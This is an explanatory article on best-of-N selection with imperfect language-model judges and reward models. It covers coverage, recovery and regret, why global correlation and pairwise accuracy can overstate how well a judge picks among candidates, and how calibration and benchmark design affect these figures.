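# Best-of-N selection with imperfect judges: how judge errors become wrong choices, and why accuracy figures can mislead

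## What best-of-N selection is and how to score a choice

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better output from a language model without changing the model. Language models generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield different answers, some better than others. A best-of-N system generates N answers to one prompt, called *candidates*, scores each one, and returns the candidate with the highest score. The *judge* is whatever does the scoring.

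The system draws candidates 1 to N for a prompt, the judge gives candidate i a score $S_i$, and the system keeps the candidate with the largest $S_i$. If several candidates tie for the top score, it picks one of them at random. This procedure uses only the judge's scores, not the answers' true quality. Checking whether the choices are good therefore requires a second number for each candidate, a *reference label* $O_i$, which comes from human raters, an answer key or a stronger judge. Reference labels also have errors, including some described below.

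The easiest judge to set up is another language model with an instruction to grade. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 return a number from 0 to 100 for each answer. A *reward model* takes more work: its developers retrain a language model to output a single number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid people to compare pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and trained a reward model on their verdicts. If r is the model's score, the training loss for one pair is

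$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{other})\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred summary's score climbs above the other's. Only the difference between two scores for the same post enters, so adding 10 to every score for one post would leave the loss unchanged. Training of this kind teaches the model to order candidates for one prompt and leaves comparisons across prompts loose.

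For code, the judge can be a set of unit tests, short programs that run the candidate on known inputs and check its output. Tests accept or reject candidates but don't rank them, so when several pass, the system has to pick one at random or use a second rule.

The obvious use of best-of-N selection is answering questions. A coding agent, a language model that reads and edits files over many steps, can also attempt the same repair many times, with each whole session counting as one candidate. Developers also use the method to pick training data. They keep the highest-scored candidates and train the next model on them, so the judge's mistakes pass into that model.

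### Where the method came from

The idea predates large language models, and researchers in language processing called it reranking. In *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing* (2005), which expanded on work Collins published in 2000, Collins and Koo used a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, to propose a set of candidate trees. A second model then reordered the trees using 500,000 extra features. Accuracy on *Wall Street Journal* text, by a measure that combines missed and spurious constituents, rose from 88.2% to 89.75%. Their reason for splitting the work in two still holds. A model that builds its output step by step has trouble accounting for a property of the finished whole, such as whether the sentence contains a verb, but a model that scores finished candidates can check for it directly.

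An early example of the method's limits comes from machine translation. *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Gildea and colleagues, 2004) examined how much a perfect reranker could improve Chinese-to-English translations. The system's first choices scored 31.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Using those human translations to pick the best of 1,024 candidates for each sentence would have raised the score to 45.3. One of the best single features, a word-by-word translation model, raised it to 32.5, a gain of about one point out of a possible 14.

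Much of today's version of best-of-N selection took shape at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The team trained a generator on grade-school maths, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict that label. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain they equated to a thirtyfold increase in size. The labels had a known flaw because a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning and still count as correct.

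Stiennon and colleagues had already used best-of-N for another purpose, to test how well a quality metric holds up as selection by that metric gets stronger, which happens as N grows. When they selected summaries by ROUGE, a count of word overlap with a human-written summary, quality as people judged it peaked at a smaller N and at a much lower level than when they selected by reward model. Names for these methods vary between papers. *V-STaR* (2024), a later paper on training verifiers, uses "Best-of-k" for the same procedure and "outcome-supervised reward model" for Cobbe's verifier.

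### A good candidate must exist, and the judge must find it

Take a task where answers are simply right or wrong. Best-of-N succeeds when at least one candidate is right and the judge picks a right one:

$$P(\text{success}) = \text{coverage} \times P(\text{judge picks a right candidate} \mid \text{at least one is right})$$

*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of the N candidates is correct. If each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others, coverage is $1-(1-p)^N$. For a problem the model solves once in a hundred tries on average, coverage is 63% at N = 100 and nearly 100% at N = 1,000. Coverage can therefore be high even when 99 in 100 candidates are wrong, which makes it hard to pick a correct one.

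Measuring coverage takes a little care. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew a large batch of M candidates for each problem, counted the correct ones, C, and computed the chance that a random subset of size k holds at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{M-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{M}{k}$$

Programmers call this figure, averaged over problems, pass@k. If 2 of 10 candidates are right and k = 3, it is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Using the observed 20% in the simpler formula gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and this shortcut underestimates the figure on average.

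A model that is more accurate on a single guess is not always a better source of candidates. Cobbe and colleagues trained their generator for up to 100 passes over the data. Its accuracy on a single guess improved almost throughout, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply, because the model had grown overconfident and its guesses were no longer varied enough. They used only two passes of training for the generator that produced candidates for the verifier.

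Brown and colleagues measured the gap between having a right answer and picking it. They took 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions, and drew 10,000 answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried three ways of picking an answer without the answer key: taking the most common final answer (majority voting), taking the answer a reward model scored highest, and taking a vote weighted by reward-model scores. Over the same range, the success rate of the method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 candidates, 126 of the 128 problems had at least one right answer among them, but that method returned a right answer for only 53. Its success rate divided by coverage, which is the second factor in the equation above, fell from 49% to 42%.

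The levelling-off is almost inevitable for majority voting. More samples only make it clearer which answer is most common, and if that answer is wrong, a few rare right ones don't change the result. Reward-model selection has no such built-in limit, because a good enough reward model could pick one right answer from among thousands of wrong ones. This reward model could not do so, although it ranked high on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models.

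A correct final answer might have been a lucky guess after bad reasoning, which would leave a better judge with no sound solution to detect. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the worked solutions behind correct answers and found over 90% of them sound, including most of those for problems the model rarely solved. That is decent evidence that a better judge had sound solutions to find. However, they checked solutions to GSM8K, the easier grade-school set that Cobbe's team built, and correct answers to the MATH problems above may have sound reasoning behind them less often. The models are also old, and repeating the runs today would give different percentages.

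Results were much better where a machine can check the answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. But the 56% is a coverage figure. The same tests picked the winning attempt and graded it, so the judge could not be wrong by the benchmark's own standard. A team with weaker tests of its own will solve a smaller share, because wrong code that passes those tests limits its success however many attempts it generates.

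Even the benchmark tests were imperfect references. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results on different runs of the same code. They also checked 122 problems from CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, and found that for 35 of the problems, at least one solution supplied as correct failed the tests.

### Measuring how good the choice was

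Most answers are better or worse by degrees, and then asking whether the judge found a right one is too crude. Suppose every candidate has a reference label between 0 and 1. Three picks are worth comparing for each prompt:

- the random pick, whose expected quality is the plain average of the candidates' labels, $O_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i O_i$;
- the best possible pick, $O_{\text{best}} = \max_i O_i$;
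- the judge's pick, $O_{\text{judge}}$, the label of the candidate with the highest score.

*Top-1 accuracy* is how often the judge's pick is the best one:

$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = P\big(\arg\max_i S_i = \arg\max_i O_i\big)$$

A random pick scores 1/N on it, so 25% with four candidates. *Recovery* is the judge's gain over a random pick as a share of the gain on offer, with E standing for the average over prompts:

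$$\text{recovery} = \frac{E[O_{\text{judge}}] - E[O_{\text{random}}]}{E[O_{\text{best}}] - E[O_{\text{random}}]}$$

Zero means no better than chance and 100% means perfect. It can go negative. *Regret* is the quality lost against the best pick, in the units of the label:

$$\text{regret} = E[O_{\text{best}} - O_{\text{judge}}]$$

Regret equals (1 − recovery) times the denominator of recovery, so if you know that denominator, you can calculate either measure from the other.

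Landesberg gives an example with four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.7425, and the best pick improves on that by 0.1575. If the judge picks the second-best candidate, it avoids the two worst but still scores 0.0425 below the random average, so recovery is −0.0425/0.1575, or about −27%. Random picking does better on average because it selects the 0.90 candidate a quarter of the time, which more than makes up for sometimes selecting the 0.69 or 0.68.

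A second prompt, by contrast, has nearly equal candidates, at 0.71, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Their average is 0.695, so choosing the best candidate instead of a random one gains an average of 0.015.

| Judge picks | Spread-out set: quality | Recovery | Regret | Near-equal set: quality | Recovery | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.90 | 100% | 0 | 0.71 | 100% | 0 |
| Second | 0.70 | −27% | 0.20 | 0.70 | 33% | 0.01 |
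| Third | 0.69 | −33% | 0.21 | 0.69 | −33% | 0.02 |
| Worst | 0.68 | −40% | 0.22 | 0.68 | −100% | 0.03 |

On the near-equal set, the worst possible choice has a recovery of −100% but a regret of only 0.03. On the spread-out set, a choice with a recovery of −27% has a regret of 0.20. Recovery is a ratio, so even a very low recovery means a small loss when there is little to gain. Recovery figures should therefore be read alongside regret.

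Top-1 accuracy has a different problem, which is that it counts every miss the same. For example, a workload might be half prompts like the first and half prompts like the second. Judge A always picks the best candidate in the spread-out sets and the second best in the near-equal ones. Judge B does the reverse. Both have a top-1 accuracy of 50%, twice the chance rate, but Judge A's recovery is 94% and Judge B's is −16%. A team using Judge B would get better results if it skipped the judging and picked at random.

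The order of averaging also matters. Recovery as defined above averages the qualities first and divides once, so prompts whose candidates differ widely in quality have the most influence. Computing recovery for each prompt and then averaging the percentages would give Judge B +37%, when its recovery as defined above is negative. The prompt-by-prompt version is also undefined when all candidates for a prompt are equally good, because the denominator is zero.

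Real judges show the same divergence, though less dramatically. Landesberg tested GPT-5 as judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidates for each prompt from differing models and instructions. Top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, which is only about 9% of the way from chance (25%) to perfect. Recovery was higher, at 21.0%, though the judge still missed 79% of the available gain in quality. So either the judge's correct choices came on prompts where the candidates differed more in quality, or its wrong choices were still decent candidates. Landesberg concludes that best-of-N is worth using when candidates for the same prompt differ meaningfully in quality and the judge can detect the difference, and that it offers little otherwise.

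All of these measures assume the reference label is correct, and errors in the label distort the score of the "best possible" pick most. Och and colleagues encountered this problem two decades ago. When they chose the best of 1,024 translations and scored the choice with the same human references, BLEU under a three-reference version of the measure rose from 28.3 to 40.0. When they chose by one reference and scored with the other three, it rose only to 31.7. Part of the difference arises because one reference is a poorer guide than several. The rest arises because the largest of a thousand noisy numbers is partly large by luck. Noisy labels therefore make the denominator of recovery too big, so a judge may be closer to the achievable best than its recovery suggests.

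### Choosing an answer is a different job from ranking models

People also use judges to compare whole models by averaging scores over many prompts, and a judge can be good enough for that but poor at picking answers. Suppose its error on a single answer is random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces the error in a model's mean score to about 0.006, small enough to separate two models whose true averages differ by 0.05. Best-of-N selection makes a separate choice for each prompt, so the errors don't average out, and an error of 0.2 is as large as the gap between the best and second-best candidates in the spread-out set above.

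A judge bias that distorts comparisons between models can leave best-of-N selection unaffected. Landesberg names judge bias as the main risk when comparing models. If a judge adds 0.1 to the score of every answer from one model because of that model's style, it will place the model too high on a leaderboard. But if all N candidates come from that model, each gets the same 0.1 and the choice among them does not change.

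## How to read a correlation between judge and reference

A prompt often raises or lowers the scores of all its candidates together. Like a judge's bias towards the model that wrote them all, this doesn't change which candidate wins. If a question is easy, most answers to it are good, so judge scores and reference labels are both high. If a request is too vague to answer well, both are low. These differences between prompts produce a correlation between scores and labels, which many teams check before they trust a judge. But this correlation doesn't show whether the judge can pick the best of four answers to the same question.

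### Prompt means and deviations

For candidate i of prompt x, split the judge score and the reference label into the prompt's average and the candidate's distance from it:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu^S_x + \varepsilon^S_{x,i}, \qquad O_{x,i} = \mu^O_x + \varepsilon^O_{x,i}$$

Best-of-N selection depends only on the deviations from each prompt's averages. All candidates for prompt x share the same average score $\mu^S_x$, so the candidate with the highest score also has the highest deviation $\varepsilon^S_{x,i}$. The label averages don't matter either, because recovery, regret and top-1 accuracy all compare candidates for the same prompt.

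The usual figure, *global correlation*, puts all prompts and candidates together and correlates S with O. *Within-prompt correlation* is the correlation of $\varepsilon^S$ with $\varepsilon^O$. If every prompt has the same number of candidates, a simple identity links the two:

$$r_{\text{global}} = \sqrt{B_S B_O}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-B_S)(1-B_O)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the prompts' average scores and average labels, and $B_S$ and $B_O$ are the shares of the variance in scores and in labels that lie between prompts. When those shares are large, the second term contributes little.

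An extreme case has three prompts with two candidates each, and a judge that reverses every pair:

| Prompt | Labels | Judge scores | Label of the judge's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |

The global correlation is 0.92, but the judge picks the worse answer every time, so recovery is −100%. In this example, 96% of the variance lies between prompts, where the judge's correlation with the reference is 1, and 4% lies within prompts, where it is −1. The identity therefore gives 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × (−1) = 0.92. Replacing each score S with 1 − S changes the global correlation to −0.92, and the judge then picks the better answer every time.

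Landesberg sketches a proof that, for any global correlation between 0 and 1 and any two recovery rates from 0 to 100%, one can construct two datasets with that correlation, one with each recovery rate.

Yes/no labels behave the same way. Let J be 1 if the judge accepts a candidate and 0 if not, let O be 1 if the candidate is correct and 0 if not, and let X be the prompt. The law of total covariance splits their agreement into two parts:

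$$\operatorname{Cov}(J,O) = \operatorname{Cov}\big(E[J\mid X],\, E[O\mid X]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(J,O\mid X)\big]$$

The correlation has two parts: the first measures whether the judge accepts more often on prompts where more answers are correct, and the second measures whether it accepts the correct answers to a given prompt. Suppose that half the prompts are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A judge accepts 90% of the answers to easy prompts and 10% of the answers to hard ones, but chooses which ones at random. Its verdicts match the reference labels 82% of the time and correlate with them at 0.64. But the second part is zero, so an accepted answer is no more likely to be correct than any other answer to the same prompt.

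### The gap in a real benchmark

Landesberg measured this effect on the 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from the previous section. Each prompt had four candidates. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote three of them, two with identical instructions and one with different instructions. A larger Llama model wrote the fourth.

The judge that recovered only 21.0% of the available gain (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%) had a global correlation of 0.47 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in judge scores and 81% of the variance in labels.

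With these numbers, the identity splits the global correlation of 0.47 into about 0.41 from agreement about prompts and about 0.06 from agreement about candidates. If the judge's scores had carried no information about which candidate was better, and nothing else had changed, the global correlation would have been about 0.41. If the judge's deviations had matched the labels' perfectly, it would have been about 0.63. Selection can therefore range from useless to perfect while the correlation rises only from 0.41 to 0.63, and few people would read 0.41 as worthless or 0.63 as flawless.

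The judge's scores also understated the differences it did detect. When a candidate's label was 0.10 above the average label for its prompt, its score was on average only 0.018 above the prompt's average score. The judge also gave equal scores to two-thirds of same-prompt pairs, which weakened the signal further.

### Bad candidates make a judge look good

Each prompt also had a fifth answer, deliberately unhelpful, which Landesberg left out of the main analysis. Including it raised the global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge was no better at telling the other four apart. Excluding ties, the judge correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs containing an unhelpful answer, but only 67.6% of the rest.

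Subtracting prompt means does not help here, because each prompt contains both the bad answer and the good ones. Suppose a prompt has four answers with labels of 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74, and the judge gives them all the same score. It picks among them at random, so its recovery is zero and its regret is 0.03. Now suppose the prompt also has a fifth answer with a label of 0.15, which the judge scores lower. The judge's within-prompt correlation is now above 0.99 and its recovery is 81%, but its regret is still 0.03 because it picks at random from the same four answers.

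The candidates in a test should therefore resemble the ones the system will choose among. If the generator often produces terrible answers, a judge that only filters those out is useful, and the higher figures are fair. If the generator rarely produces such answers, the higher figures come from an easier task than the judge will have in use.

### Five judges and one source of labels

Landesberg also ran five named judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts, of which between 486 and 500 had complete scores for each judge:

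| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Global correlation is higher than within-prompt correlation for all five judges, but it ranks them in the same order as recovery does, while within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Global correlation can therefore be a reasonable guide to which judge is better when every judge scores the same candidates. It is much less useful as a threshold for accepting a judge, or for comparing results from different data. In a small pilot with 24 prompts and four fresh answers to each from one Llama model, GPT-4.1-mini had a global correlation of 0.70, higher than in the table, but a recovery of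 only 2.2%. The exact recovery figure is unreliable with so few prompts, but the high correlation didn't guarantee good choices.

How far to trust the table depends on who made the labels. Landesberg's paper, a single-author preprint, takes them from an earlier project and doesn't name their source. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes the likely source, a benchmark that also started from 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and used the same mix of five Llama configurations, including the unhelpful one. GPT-5 produced that benchmark's labels by scoring each response once.

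If those are the labels, the table measures agreement with GPT-5, and OpenAI's judges may have an advantage. GPT-5.2 may lead because it judges well, or because it is closely related to GPT-5 and shares its preferences and mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 only narrowly beats GPT-4.1-mini, a budget model, which might be because the labels favour OpenAI's judges, but this is weak evidence. Human ratings of the same answers could distinguish between these explanations.

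The two papers also report different judges. In the earlier paper, Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-4.1-nano, the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, as the judge and GPT-5 only for labels. The later preprint names GPT-5 as the judge, run at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. But the earlier paper reports that GPT-5 did not offer that setting.

Other evidence also suggests that the judge was GPT-4.1-nano. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) reanalysed a public sample of the earlier project's data, whose documentation names GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. That judge gave a score of exactly 0.85 to 61% of 480 labelled responses, so its scores were coarse, like those in the main benchmark. It gave tied scores in 21 of 29 same-prompt comparisons between similar configurations (72%), close to the two-thirds that Landesberg reports. In a test where Landesberg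 names GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and uses labels from GPT-5.2, the global and within-prompt correlations were 0.49 and 0.29, almost the same as in the main benchmark. But recovery was only 2%, so the match is incomplete.

The main benchmark probably shows how well a cheap judge predicts GPT-5's scores. If GPT-5 was both judge and labeller, the result is stranger, because a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 would mean that its scores as judge barely agreed with its own labels about which answer was better. The recovery of 21.0% would then reflect noisy labels as well as poor choices. Either way, the result is not a reliable measure of GPT-5's skill as a judge. The split between prompt means and deviations still holds, because it is arithmetic that applies to any labels.

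Landesberg repeated the analysis on maths problems, where the labels don't depend on anyone's taste. The 512 problems came from a public benchmark for reward models, and each had 32 candidates marked correct or incorrect. Differences between problems accounted for only 30% of the variance in labels, compared with 81% in the main benchmark, so they could inflate the global correlation less. The global correlation was 0.38, and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30. Even with objective labels and a smaller gap between the two correlations, recovery was only 30%, so the judge still did not choose well.

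Within-prompt correlation doesn't determine recovery by itself either. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, another reward-model benchmark, the correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 86.7%. On 300 prompts from HelpSteer2, a collection of rated answers, the correlation was 0.62 and recovery was 49.5%. The RewardBench 2 prompts had four candidates each, and the HelpSteer2 prompts had two.

### Why rescaling the scores doesn't help

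A natural response to a poor judge is to calibrate it, which means using a sample of labeled answers to learn a function that turns raw scores into better estimates of quality. If answers scored 80 usually have labels near 0.6, the function maps 80 to 0.6. *Isotonic regression*, a common method, finds the step function that best fits the labels without ever decreasing as the score rises.

Applying a strictly increasing function f to the judge's scores can't correct the order of two candidates. If $S_i > S_j$, then $f(S_i) > f(S_j)$, so the same candidate wins. This holds even if each prompt has its own strictly increasing function. Isotonic regression can have flat steps, which turn small score differences into ties. But a tie replaces the judge's choice with a random one and adds no information about which answer is better.

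Landesberg tried this on all five judges, using isotonic regression. Global correlation rose by 23% on average, while recovery changed by −0.3 percentage points. Within-prompt correlation also rose, by 10%, because it depends on the spacing of scores as well as their order. A team that sees within-prompt correlation improve after calibration should therefore check recovery too.

A function that also uses other facts about a candidate can change the order, for better or worse. When Landesberg added response length, recovery rose by 2.6 points on average, but the share of untied pairs in the right order fell by 3.7 points. Length broke many ties, and even a poor tie-breaker can do better than choosing at random.

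Calibration is useful for estimating averages. When Landesberg and Narayan used it to estimate the average quality of whole models, it cut the typical error by 72%. The same correction can greatly improve a comparison of models without improving best-of-N selection.

### When prompt means matter

Prompt means become useful when selecting among answers to different prompts. For example, a team filtering training data might pool the answers to thousands of prompts and keep the top 30%. The judge that reversed every pair in the three-prompt example would do well at this task. It would correctly pick the answers labeled 0.9 and 0.8 as the best two of the six.

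In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much prompt means contribute. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored the answers with six reward models and kept the top 30% by each model's scores. They then generated twelve other answers to each prompt, subtracted those answers' average score from each original answer's score, and selected again. The subtraction didn't change the order of answers within any prompt, so best-of-N selection would have chosen the same answers before and after.

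Subtracting the prompt averages made the pooled selection worse for all six models. With raw scores, the selected answers had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The subtraction lowered that average by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the model with the largest loss, half the selected answers changed. The new answers had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the ones they replaced. Two Claude models used as judges also selected lower-rated answers after the subtraction.

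The largest loss came from a model trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. That kind of training, as in Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, doesn't constrain a prompt's average score, so the average wasn't guaranteed to be informative, though it was here.

The researchers also trained matched versions of small reward models. One version learned both the average rating for each prompt and the differences among its answers, and another learned only the differences. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version that learned only the differences correctly ordered slightly more pairs of answers to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected from the pool had an average rating 0.118 points lower. A team that chose between the two by within-prompt accuracy would pick the worse one for filtering data.

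The test measures the quality of the answers kept, not their value for training. Raw scores favour prompts that already have good answers, so filtering on them may discard most of the hard prompts. The benefit also depends on the data. Differences between prompts made up 26% of the variance in HelpSteer's ratings but almost none in HelpSteer2's.

### Ranking whole models

For comparing models, Landesberg treats global agreement as often the appropriate measure, but averaging doesn't remove errors that favour one model over another.

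Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that such errors can reverse a ranking even when the judge is usually right. Suppose a judge model answers yes/no questions with 80% accuracy, and its answers are the answer key for other models. Model A is correct on 85% of the questions and model B on 90%, and both are correct wherever the judge is. On the 20% that the judge gets wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong. Model A therefore loses 5 points and scores 95%, while model B loses 10 and scores 90%. Model B is better but scores lower because it correctly answers more of the questions that the judge gets wrong.

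Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but the effect still appears. The researchers used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and ranked ten leading models of mid-2024 against it. The judge was 79% accurate, yet the ranking differed greatly from the true one.

They also worked out how far apart two models' average scores must be for agreement alone to guarantee the right order. If a judge agrees with the truth on a fraction r of a model's answers, its estimate of that model's average score can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction, so the two models must differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, that is 30 percentage points. For models that differ by two points, agreement would have to be above 99%.

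Those are worst cases, and judges often do better. In Landesberg and Narayan's tests, raw judge averages ranked 90.9% of configuration pairs correctly, as measured by GPT-5's labels. But there were only five configurations, and one was deliberately unhelpful, which made four of the ten pairs easy. The judge's errors also differed between configurations. A calibration learned on one ordinary Llama configuration worked on the other three, but overrated the unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

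A small set of true labels can remove the bias. The team has the judge score a large number of a model's answers and obtains true scores for some of them. It then adds the average difference between true score and judge score in the labelled set to the judge's overall average. Dorner and colleagues show that, when true scores are yes/no, the best version of this method can increase the effective number of labels by at most a factor of

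$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation across prompts between the judge's scores and the true scores for that one model's answers. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33, so 75 labels can do the work of 100 at best.

If the judge's verdicts are also yes/no, and they agree with the truth at least 50% of the time but no more often than the model answers correctly, ρ² is at most one half. Such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, so its rejections don't reliably show which answers are wrong. The factor is then at most 2, however many judge scores are added. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Dorner and colleagues saw larger savings only when leading models of the time judged much weaker ones.

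## How to read a pairwise accuracy or a benchmark rank

Published tests of judges usually count correct comparisons instead of computing correlations. A tester takes two answers to the same prompt, one of which the reference label marks as better, and checks whether the judge gives that one the higher score. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs the judge gets right, and a coin flip gets 50%. Because both answers share a prompt, recognising easy questions doesn't help the judge, so pairwise accuracy is a better guide to selection than global correlation. But a judge that gets 90% of pairs right can still pick a wrong answer more than half the time when choosing among eight.

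Two pairwise accuracies are comparable only if the testers treated ties the same way. Landesberg's main judge gave equal scores to about two-thirds of same-prompt pairs and ordered 67.6% of the rest correctly. Its pairwise accuracy is 68% if the tester leaves ties out, 56% if each tie counts as half a success, and 23% if ties count as failures. Counting ties as half a success gives the rate at which a system would choose the better of two candidates if it broke ties at random.

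### Choosing one from eight

Suppose a prompt has eight candidates, one correct and seven wrong, and the judge scores the correct one above a given wrong one 90% of the time. To pick the correct candidate, the judge must score it above all seven wrong ones. If the seven comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be $0.9^7$, or 48%. But they aren't independent, because they all use the same score for the correct candidate. If that score is high, the correct candidate is likely to win every comparison, and if the score is low, it may lose several.

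To see how much this matters, let U be the probability that the correct candidate, given the score it received, beats one randomly drawn wrong candidate. Assume that the wrong candidates' scores are independent draws from one distribution. Pairwise accuracy is then the average of U, the chance of picking the correct candidate is the average of $U^7$, and

$$(E[U])^7 \;\le\; E[U^7] \;\le\; E[U]$$

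With E[U] = 0.9, success lies between 48% and 90%. The lower bound follows from Jensen's inequality. The curve $u^7$ bends upwards, so the average of the seventh powers is at least the seventh power of the average. The upper bound holds because the seventh power of a number between 0 and 1 is never larger than the number itself. Success is 48% if U is 0.9 on every prompt, and 90% if the judge puts the correct candidate first on 90% of prompts and last on the other 10%.

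An intermediate case shows why it helps that the correct candidate has the same score in every comparison. On half the prompts, that score is so high that the correct candidate always wins. On the other half, it beats each of the seven wrong candidates independently with probability 0.8. Pairwise accuracy is still 90%, but the judge picks the correct candidate on only (1 + 0.8⁷)/2, or about 60%, of prompts. A correct candidate that has already beaten six wrong ones probably belongs to the high-scoring half, so its chance of beating the seventh is 96% rather than 90%.

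The next table shows how success changes with N when exactly one candidate is correct and pairwise accuracy stays at 90%. The column for normal scores assumes that the scores of correct and wrong candidates follow bell curves of equal width.

| Candidates | Random pick | Lower bound | Normal scores | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 25% | 73% | 78% | 90% |
| 8 | 13% | 48% | 65% | 90% |
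| 16 | 6% | 21% | 53% | 90% |

The judge is well above chance in every row. But the gap between the bounds widens as N grows, so the same pairwise accuracy is a weaker guide to how well the judge chooses among 16 candidates than among four. The task is usually easier when several candidates are correct, because the judge only has to pick one of them.

Success can also fall below the lower bound if the wrong candidates' scores are not independent draws. Suppose each prompt has one correct candidate and seven wrong ones. On 70% of prompts, exactly one wrong candidate outscores the correct one, and the judge makes no other mistakes. It gets one comparison in seven wrong on those prompts, so its pairwise accuracy is 1 − 0.7/7, or 90%, but it picks the correct candidate only 30% of the time. This is the worst possible result for a judge with 90% pairwise accuracy in this setup, because each error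 causes a wrong choice on a different prompt.

### What the average hides

Pairwise accuracy gives every error the same weight, but best-of-N selection depends only on which candidate the judge ranks first. Four candidates of different quality make six pairs. If a judge orders them correctly except for swapping the best two, its pairwise accuracy is 83%, but it never picks the best candidate. If it swaps only the worst two, its accuracy is the same and it always picks the best. A judge that ranks the best candidate first and reverses the other three also always picks the best, though its pairwise accuracy is only 50%.

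*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with 100% pairwise accuracy is optimal for best-of-N selection. Below 100%, the effect on selection depends on which pairs the model ranks incorrectly.

Some benchmarks avoid part of this problem by testing a choice directly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five, the judge has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random picks would score 25%. The sixth uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the judge prefers all of them to the wrong ones without strongly favouring one right answer. Judges scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs.

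Even when a judge must choose among four answers, its score depends on how the testers made the wrong ones. For the Focus area, Malik and colleagues had a language model alter each prompt slightly, then used answers to the altered prompt, which were off topic for the original. For precise instruction following, they added a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u", and used answers that broke it. The reward model with the highest overall score got 98.4% on Focus and 66.3% on precise instruction following, so its average of 84.1% doesn't describe its accuracy on either task. A benchmark with many easy comparisons can overstate how well a judge will choose among real candidates that are close in quality, much as deliberately unhelpful answers inflated correlations in Landesberg's data.

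Pairwise accuracy also depends on which models wrote the answers. Benchmarks often compare answers from different language models, and RewardBench 2 drew on 20. Suppose that model A's answer is better than model B's on 80% of prompts, and that a judge always prefers A's answer because of its style. The judge's pairwise accuracy is 80%. If a system then draws all its candidates from A, style no longer separates them, so the judge picks at random and its accuracy falls to chance.

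### Area under the curve, pooled and within prompts

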